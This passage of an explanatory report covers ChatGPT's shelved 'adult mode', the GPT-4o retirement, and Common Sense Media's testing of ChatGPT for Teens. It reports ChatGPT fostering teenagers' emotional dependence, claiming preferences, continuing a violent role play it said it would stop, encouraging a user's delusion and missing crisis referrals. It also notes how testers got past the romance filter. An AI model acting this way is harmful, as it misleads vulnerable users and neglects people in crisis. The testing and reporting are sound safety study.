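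OpenAI does not seem to have replied to the essay publicly. The company did publish before-and-after comparisons of ChatGPT's answers, but Adler was asking about users, and he had a point. A trend would be more useful for some of the figures than for others. The share of users with signs of psychosis might stay level even if ChatGPT became perfect, because many of them would be ill anyway. But nobody would be attached to ChatGPT if it didn't exist, so a rise in the share of users attached to it after OpenAI made the model friendlier would be a warning sign.

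### Missed dates and the advisers' warning

The press began calling the planned setting for erotic text "adult mode". On December 11, Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that she expected it in the first quarter of 2026. Peters (2025) reported in *ChatGPT’s ‘adult mode’ is expected to debut in Q1 2026* that the company wanted to improve its age prediction first.

In January OpenAI briefed the Expert Council on the plan, and all eight members opposed it, according to the Wall Street Journal. They warned that AI erotica could make people unhealthily dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach." The council is advisory and has no veto, but OpenAI had already told members that it intended to go ahead,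 so it seems to have asked for their advice after making the decision.

Some staff shared the advisers' concerns, listing compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme material and the loss of real romantic and social relationships, The Decoder writes. Ryan Beiermeister, who led product policy, lost her job early in 2026, soon after raising concerns about adult mode. According to TechRadar, OpenAI told the Journal that the reason was an allegation of discrimination, not her objections, and she called the allegation "absolutely false."

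OpenAI was also having trouble keeping minors out. The Journal found that its age prediction had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, around 100 million teenagers used ChatGPT each week, so the error would affect about 12 million of them. OpenAI responded that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

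Press reports differed on how users' ages would be checked, so it is unclear whether those 12 million could have reached the erotica. Altman had promised it to "verified adults", and Business Today (2026) wrote that users would probably have to verify their age. In that case, a teenager would have needed more than a wrong guess by the software to get in. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) described a system that relied on prediction instead of firm identity checks, which would have let in far more teenagers.

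In early March OpenAI delayed the launch again, to focus on "work that is a higher priority for more users". Later that month it told the Journal that it still believed in treating adults like adults, but that "getting the experience right will take more time." Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge About OpenAI’s “Adult Mode”* that a spokeswoman described the planned content as text-only "smut rather than pornography", with encouragement to seek relationships in the real world.

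### The shelving

On March 26, 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Financial Times report that it had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. The company said it wanted to do long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a product decision. It said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence" on the subject, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*. A spokesperson told the news agency AFP that the company had "nothing further to add," according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

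The other explanations come mostly from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times. Some employees doubted that erotica fitted OpenAI's mission of benefiting humanity. A former senior employee said the issue was part of why he left: "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections." Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Engineers also struggled to get explicit writing from models that OpenAI had trained to avoid it. When they used training data with sexual content, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality, which were hard to filter out.

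Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons mattered most. The business explanation fits the timing, because OpenAI shut down its video app Sora the same week and was dropping what it called "side quests" to focus on coding and office tools. Axios' *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) describes both decisions as part of a turn toward business customers, who bring in more dependable revenue. But OpenAI's stated reason is awkward for Altman even if it wasn't the main one. In October he had written that the company could safely relax its restrictions. Five months later it said it did not know enough about the effects of erotic chats or of attachment, and nobody had known more about those effects in October.

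OpenAI has not revived the plan. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT's limits on erotic content remained. OpenAI does not appear to have launched the mode by December.

### Should ChatGPT write erotica for adults?

In May 2024, long before Altman's post, OpenAI wrote in the first version of its Model Spec that it was exploring whether to allow erotica "in age-appropriate contexts". Michigan Public (2024) reported that Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that people should have as much control as possible unless they break the law or violate other people's rights, but that she ruled out deepfakes. Written erotica is legal for adults in most democracies, and bookshops sell plenty of it. On this view, OpenAI needs a reason to refuse an adult's request for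 it, whatever the adult's reason for asking.

Refusing to offer erotica also doesn't remove the demand for it. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) cites a Brigham Young University institute's finding that about one in five American adults have used a chatbot to simulate a romantic partner. 404 Media noted that people already prompt general chatbots into erotic role play that the chatbots' terms forbid. An expert quoted by Axios expected smaller, more entrepreneurial companies to take over the market that OpenAI and its large competitors avoid. If those companies check ages less carefully, OpenAI's caution could leave some users worse off. That possibility is a reason to regulate the whole market, but only a weak reason for OpenAI to enter it.

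Critics also suspected a commercial motive. In *Dating chatbot expert* (O'Brien, 2025), a researcher of dating chatbots argued that ChatGPT subscriptions were not earning much, so erotica would bring OpenAI "quick money". The Journal reported that Altman himself had suggested it would increase growth and revenue. The investors who saw little upside evidently expected a smaller gain. A profit motive doesn't refute the argument from autonomy, since publishers of romance novels want money too, but it does mean that OpenAI's word alone shouldn't settle whether the product is safe.

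Amanda Askell, a philosopher at the rival AI company Anthropic, wrote that people often confuse AI erotica with AI romantic relationships, and that relationships worried her more because they could make users "pretty vulnerable to the AI company in many ways." The distinction is useful because the argument from autonomy is strongest for someone who asks for a single explicit story, while most of the Expert Council's fears are about people who return to the same affectionate character every night. They could come to rely on that character emotionally even if it never wrote anything explicit.

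OpenAI shelved only the erotica. In March it prioritized other work over adult mode, including "personality improvements" and "personalization", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*. If Askell is right, the erotica was the less worrying half of what Altman had announced in October, and the company kept working on the other half.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

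Some users had become strongly attached to GPT-4o. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. It said only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that newer models now offered the warmth and control over style that people had valued in it.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's following. Only paying customers had been able to select the model since August, so most of the people in OpenAI's total could not have chosen it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI also had a safety reason for retiring the model, because its own clinicians had judged GPT-4o clearly worse than its successor in all three kinds of sensitive conversation.

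Users got two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's removal, compared with none in August, but many were still distraught. They organized petitions and wrote about losing a friend or partner, and some were bitter that the model would disappear the day before Valentine's Day. When Altman appeared on a live technology show in early February, viewers flooded the chat with protests about GPT-4o. He said that relationships with chatbots were no longer an abstract concern and that OpenAI had to worry about them more. In October, his condition for a chatbot that acts like a friend had been that the user wanted one. The people in the chat easily met it, since they had sought out GPT-4o and were paying to keep it.

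## 2026: ChatGPT for Teens is tested, and Altman answers for adults in crisis

OpenAI's September 2025 rules for teenagers mostly covered which subjects ChatGPT would discuss with them. On August 18, 2026, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, which also limits how much the chatbot may act like a friend.

### What changed for teenagers

ChatGPT for Teens is a set of settings, filters and features that switch on when a user gives an age between 13 and 17 or when OpenAI's software estimates that the user is under 18. It is not a separate app or model. It launched worldwide, with the rollout in Australia due to be completed on September 8, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

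Much of ChatGPT for Teens is about schoolwork. Study mode gives hints and questions instead of answers, and parents or teenagers can set hours when new chats start in study mode. Teenagers also get reminders to take breaks and reminders that ChatGPT is an AI. OpenAI added eating disorders to the subjects that can trigger an alert to a linked parent.

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) summarizes the Model Spec's rules on friendliness. When the user is a teenager, ChatGPT should avoid romantic talk, should not foster emotional dependence on itself, and should not suggest that it is conscious or feels anything. It should also refuse first-person sexual or violent role play, even when it isn't graphic. These rules come much closer than the 2025 ones to addressing what the Raines had complained about.

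The same launch let teenagers choose a "friendly" style and turn up the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm. OpenAI's rules mostly restrict what ChatGPT claims to be, but Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model is told to claim about itself. The randomized trials by Kirk and colleagues, in which changing a model's manner increased attachment, support this point.

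### What Common Sense Media tested

Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group where Robbie Torney works, had just finished testing ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts when OpenAI announced the launch. It ran the same prompts again between August 25 and September 28, for a total of more than 4,000, about half of them before the launch. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published on October 7, rates the chatbot an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18 and asks OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safe. The group receives funding from OpenAI, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), so it is hard to dismiss as a hostile critic.

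Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role play both before and after the launch, and it generally did not give testers self-harm methods or plans for restrictive eating. The romance filter was easier to get around if testers didn't mention romance. When a tester talked to ChatGPT as a jealous partner would, it sometimes played along. With violent role play, it said it would not continue a scene and then continued it.

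The most serious results concern teenagers in crisis. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the group's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis referral. An answer counted as a referral if it named a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource. The table shows how ChatGPT answered those 201 prompts on a 13-year-old's account.

| ChatGPT's answer | Before launch | After launch |
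|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Named a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Gave at least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language | 88% | 78% |

ChatGPT for Teens missed 26% of the referrals, or about 52 of the 201, while the older version missed 23%. The difference is roughly six prompts, and a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on another day, so this is weak evidence that the newer version is worse overall. The share of answers to depression prompts that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3%, which is harder to attribute to chance.

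At least three-quarters of the "missed" answers, those without a referral, must still have recommended a trusted adult, since 94% of all answers did. That is often good advice, but it is much less useful to a teenager whose parents are part of the problem, as they were for one of the characters the testers played.

I expect most parents to care less about these averages than about the prompts on suicide and self-harm, where a referral mattered most. ChatGPT gave a referral for 88% of those prompts in both rounds, below the group's threshold of 95%.

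The clinical reviewers thought much of the advice was sound, and in places better than before. Before the launch, though, nearly every answer to a crisis prompt had included a question, usually to check whether the teenager was in immediate danger. Afterward, only 13% did. The new answers were about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level on matched prompts rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

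Common Sense Media acknowledges the limits of the comparison. It ran the two rounds one after the other, so a change in the underlying model could account for any difference between them. It tested only from the San Francisco Bay Area, did not measure how often its raters agreed, and did not test voice mode or the settings for style and tone. Because it left out the style and tone settings, Torney and Radesky's question about warmth remains unanswered. These limits do little to excuse the missed referrals, which are a problem whether or not the new settings caused them.

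### Why no alerts came

The testers also created more than a dozen new teenage accounts, linked each to a parent's, and talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

Alerts did arrive for two older accounts that the testers had used for weeks. Before the launch, one account triggered two alerts, which came three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, the other triggered two within an hour of testing on the relevant topics. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's accumulated history and not on how serious a message is.

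OpenAI offered another explanation, telling Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It also told the Associated Press that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media checked and found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it stood by its interpretation.

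OpenAI's explanation fits the lack of alerts on the first kind of account but not on the second. It does weaken the theory about history, because the accounts that produced alerts had been both linked and used for weeks. Half the new accounts also belonged to characters with eating disorders, and OpenAI did not turn on eating-disorder alerts until September 10, more than three weeks after announcing them, so earlier conversations on those accounts could not have triggered one. A better test would link the accounts, wait a day, and then have some testers chat about homework for weeks while others disclosed a crisis right away.

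Even if OpenAI's explanation is right, a mother who links the accounts because she is worried about her child that night will get no alerts for the first three hours. OpenAI added this waiting period to its help page only after reviewing the group's draft. Its explanation also doesn't address the missed referrals, which don't depend on linking.

### Teenagers with adult accounts

Teenagers can avoid all of this by giving a false age. Age prediction is supposed to catch them, so testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days, they sent about 1,000 prompts on middle school, puberty, summer camp and needing a lift from their parents. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its answers, but none of the accounts moved to the teenage version.

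A week may be too short to test software that relies partly on long-term usage patterns, and several test accounts can't give an error rate for the whole system. But Altman's rule from September 2025 was to use the teenage version "if there is doubt", and a user who says she is 13 surely creates doubt. Adults complain of losing the adult version because of their habits, so it is odd that an account whose user claims to be in middle school keeps it.

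This result also complicates the group's main recommendation. If OpenAI closed ChatGPT to known teenagers, some would register as adults and, on this evidence, continue to be treated as adults, with fewer protections than before. Common Sense Media proposes to solve this by treating everyone who has not verified their age as a minor. That might work, but OpenAI would have to ask hundreds of millions of adults for proof of age, a much larger "privacy compromise" than the one Altman had accepted.

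### Does it still act like a friend?

To test the new rules on friendliness, the group ran 168 prompts about relationships, growing up and ChatGPT itself on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old. Most answers showed the same behavior as before the launch, and several were nearly word for word the same. ChatGPT named a favorite color, described what it enjoyed doing with people, and agreed to talk all night, though it noted that sleep was important. When a tester said that friends were worried about how much the tester talked to it, ChatGPT took the worry seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

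Not all of these are equally bad. Under the Model Spec, the model should not *initiate* talk of friendship, and in many of the tests the teenager started it. The group also counts phrases like "I'm glad you told me" as implying feelings. Strictly speaking they do, but a chatbot that avoided them with a frightened 14-year-old might sound cold, much like the flat refusals Vaishnavi J had warned about.

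It is more worrying that ChatGPT rarely suggested telling a trusted adult when the risk was testers' attachment to ChatGPT, though it reliably did so when they described a risk from another person, such as a stranger online or an aggressive brother. There is no good excuse for that difference, since ChatGPT can send a teenager to a parent or counselor without sounding cold.

Break reminders did little to help. Testers saw two in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none in three-hour sessions of almost 400 prompts spread over several chats, so the reminders seem to depend on the length of one conversation rather than the time a teenager spends on ChatGPT.

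Torney told Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, that parents who believe the announcements will expect alerts when a child is in trouble, a chatbot that doesn't act like a friend, and one that won't just do the homework. He said the new version wasn't behaving very differently from the old one on any of these. The homework tests support him. With Study mode off, ChatGPT usually offered a reminder about it but still completed every assignment.

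### OpenAI's own scores

OpenAI's tests were more favorable. With the launch, the company began publishing separate results for users under 18 in its system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all six categories, including sexual content and emotional reliance. The largest gains were in the categories covering eating disorders and age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI had also built its rules for teenagers into the later stages of Astra's training so that the model would rely less on external filters.

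The scores measure how well a model's answers follow OpenAI's rules for teenagers in difficult cases, many of them adversarial and drawn from real use. A model scores well on sexual content if it refuses what those rules forbid. When OpenAI introduced its general test for emotional reliance in October 2025, it said the test checks for content that violates its policies on unhealthy dependence or attachment. The company warns that the under-18 scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary conversations.

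The two sets of results are easier to reconcile given that OpenAI checks whether an answer broke a rule, while Common Sense Media also checks whether it did something a clinician would want. An answer that gently tells a depressed teenager to talk to her mother might break no rule and still count as a missed referral. An answer in which ChatGPT names a favorite color might also pass one test and fail the other.

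They may also describe different models. MacRumors reports that GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT on October 7, nine days after the testers finished, so the testers probably used mostly older models. ChatGPT for Teens may have improved since then. OpenAI has also released newer models, including GPT-6.2 in November, but a better score on OpenAI's own test would not show that alerts reach parents or that age prediction identifies teenagers with adult accounts.

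### Sophie Rottenberg and the privacy of the dead

None of these protections would have applied to Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide at 29 in early 2025. For months she had confided in a therapist persona on ChatGPT. Her family discovered the conversations only after her death.

Altman discussed her case in an October 2026 interview with Vanity Fair. He said experts are unsure what to do in such situations, and that private chats should not go to researchers without consent.

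Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, had argued in a New York Times essay in August 2025 that ChatGPT made it easier for Sophie to hide how ill she was from the people around her. Reiley acknowledged that much of the chatbot's advice was sensible and that it had urged her daughter to seek professional help. But she objected that it didn't alert anyone to the danger, whereas a human therapist would have interrupted the session to make a safety plan and might have had to tell somebody.

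Altman's first point is partly right. According to Reiley's essay, Sophie was also seeing a human therapist but kept her darkest thoughts from the therapist, and Reiley suspected that Sophie feared the consequences of sharing them. If ChatGPT had been known to report people, she might not have confided in it either. Police also can't usefully visit every user who shows signs of suicidal planning, and a visit can itself be frightening or dangerous. If the share of such users is still what OpenAI estimated in October 2025, there would be about 1.5 million of them every week among the billion weekly users it now claims.

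But there are options between calling the police and doing nothing. ChatGPT could ask adults, while they are well, to choose a friend it may contact in an emergency, which OpenAI said in August 2025 it was considering. It could also press harder for a safety plan. Experts may disagree about when to break someone's confidence, but that doesn't justify being vague about the easier steps.

Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of leading models. In results published on August 31, 2026, it found that newer models were significantly better when the crisis was obvious but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role play about suicide.

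Altman's second point makes the problem in his first harder to solve. If experts don't know what helps, they need to study real conversations, including those of people who later died. Requiring consent is a good rule for living users, who may have told ChatGPT things they would never tell a researcher. But OpenAI applies a looser standard to itself. According to Common Sense Media, it trains its models on users' conversations, including teenagers', unless they opt out. Using its own records is different from giving them to outsiders, but the difference isn't in how clearly users agreed.

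A dead user can't consent, so a strict version of Altman's rule would make the most informative conversations permanently unavailable. Asking the family is the obvious alternative, and in Sophie's case it would be fairly easy, since her parents already had the conversations and her mother had written about them. It works less well as a general rule. Many people confide in a chatbot because they don't want their parents to know, and a parent's permission doesn't show what the user would have wanted. US rules on research with human subjects offer little guidance because they protect only living people.

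Asking users in advance would be better, much as people register as organ donors. Users could decide whether, after their death, approved researchers may read their conversations with names removed, and whether their family may see them. The people who agreed would not be typical of all users, and researchers would also need conversations from people who survived to tell which answers had helped. OpenAI has already given Transluce anonymized information about how people use ChatGPT for mental health support, which the group used to make its simulations more realistic.

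### Too cautious or not cautious enough

Altman had faced the same conflict twice earlier in 2026. In January, Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, told people not to let their loved ones use ChatGPT. Altman replied that Musk sometimes complained that ChatGPT was too restrictive and at other times that it was too relaxed. He wrote that some of its almost one billion users would be in fragile states, and that OpenAI had to protect them while still letting everyone else benefit. He described the problem fairly but did not say how many extra restrictions he would accept to prevent one death.

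The other case involved danger to other people. In February 2026 a shooter killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account the previous June over violent content but decided that the case did not meet its threshold for alerting the police. Altman later apologized to the town for not alerting them.

His September 2025 post had already made an exception to privacy for threats to others, so the mistake was in applying it. OpenAI had either set the threshold for alerting the police too high or misjudged the case. With a lower threshold, it would report more people like the shooter, but also more people who were writing fiction or venting. The apology is therefore of little help in cases like Sophie's, where the user is a danger only to herself and has a stronger claim to decide who knows.

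### Should adults get the teenagers' protections?

Critics object that OpenAI doesn't give adults protections it considers necessary for teenagers. Sophie was 29, and Allan Brooks was an adult with a job when he spent three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT encouraged. OpenAI tells its models not to encourage dependence in users of any age, but the GPT-6 Astra card confirms that its limits on emotional reliance are stricter for teenagers.

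Altman can answer with his principle of treating adults like adults. If OpenAI applied the teenage rules to everyone, hundreds of millions of people would lose freedoms for the sake of a small minority, some of whom would stop confiding in ChatGPT or move to a chatbot with no safeguards.

That is a strong argument against the rules that take something away from adults, but many of the protections for teenagers take nothing away. A hotline number, a question about whether someone is safe or a reminder to take a break leaves an adult free to do what she likes. OpenAI could ban ChatGPT from claiming to have feelings by default and let adults turn the ban off. Freedom, as Altman defines it, requires that adults be able to refuse these protections, but it allows OpenAI to have them on by default.
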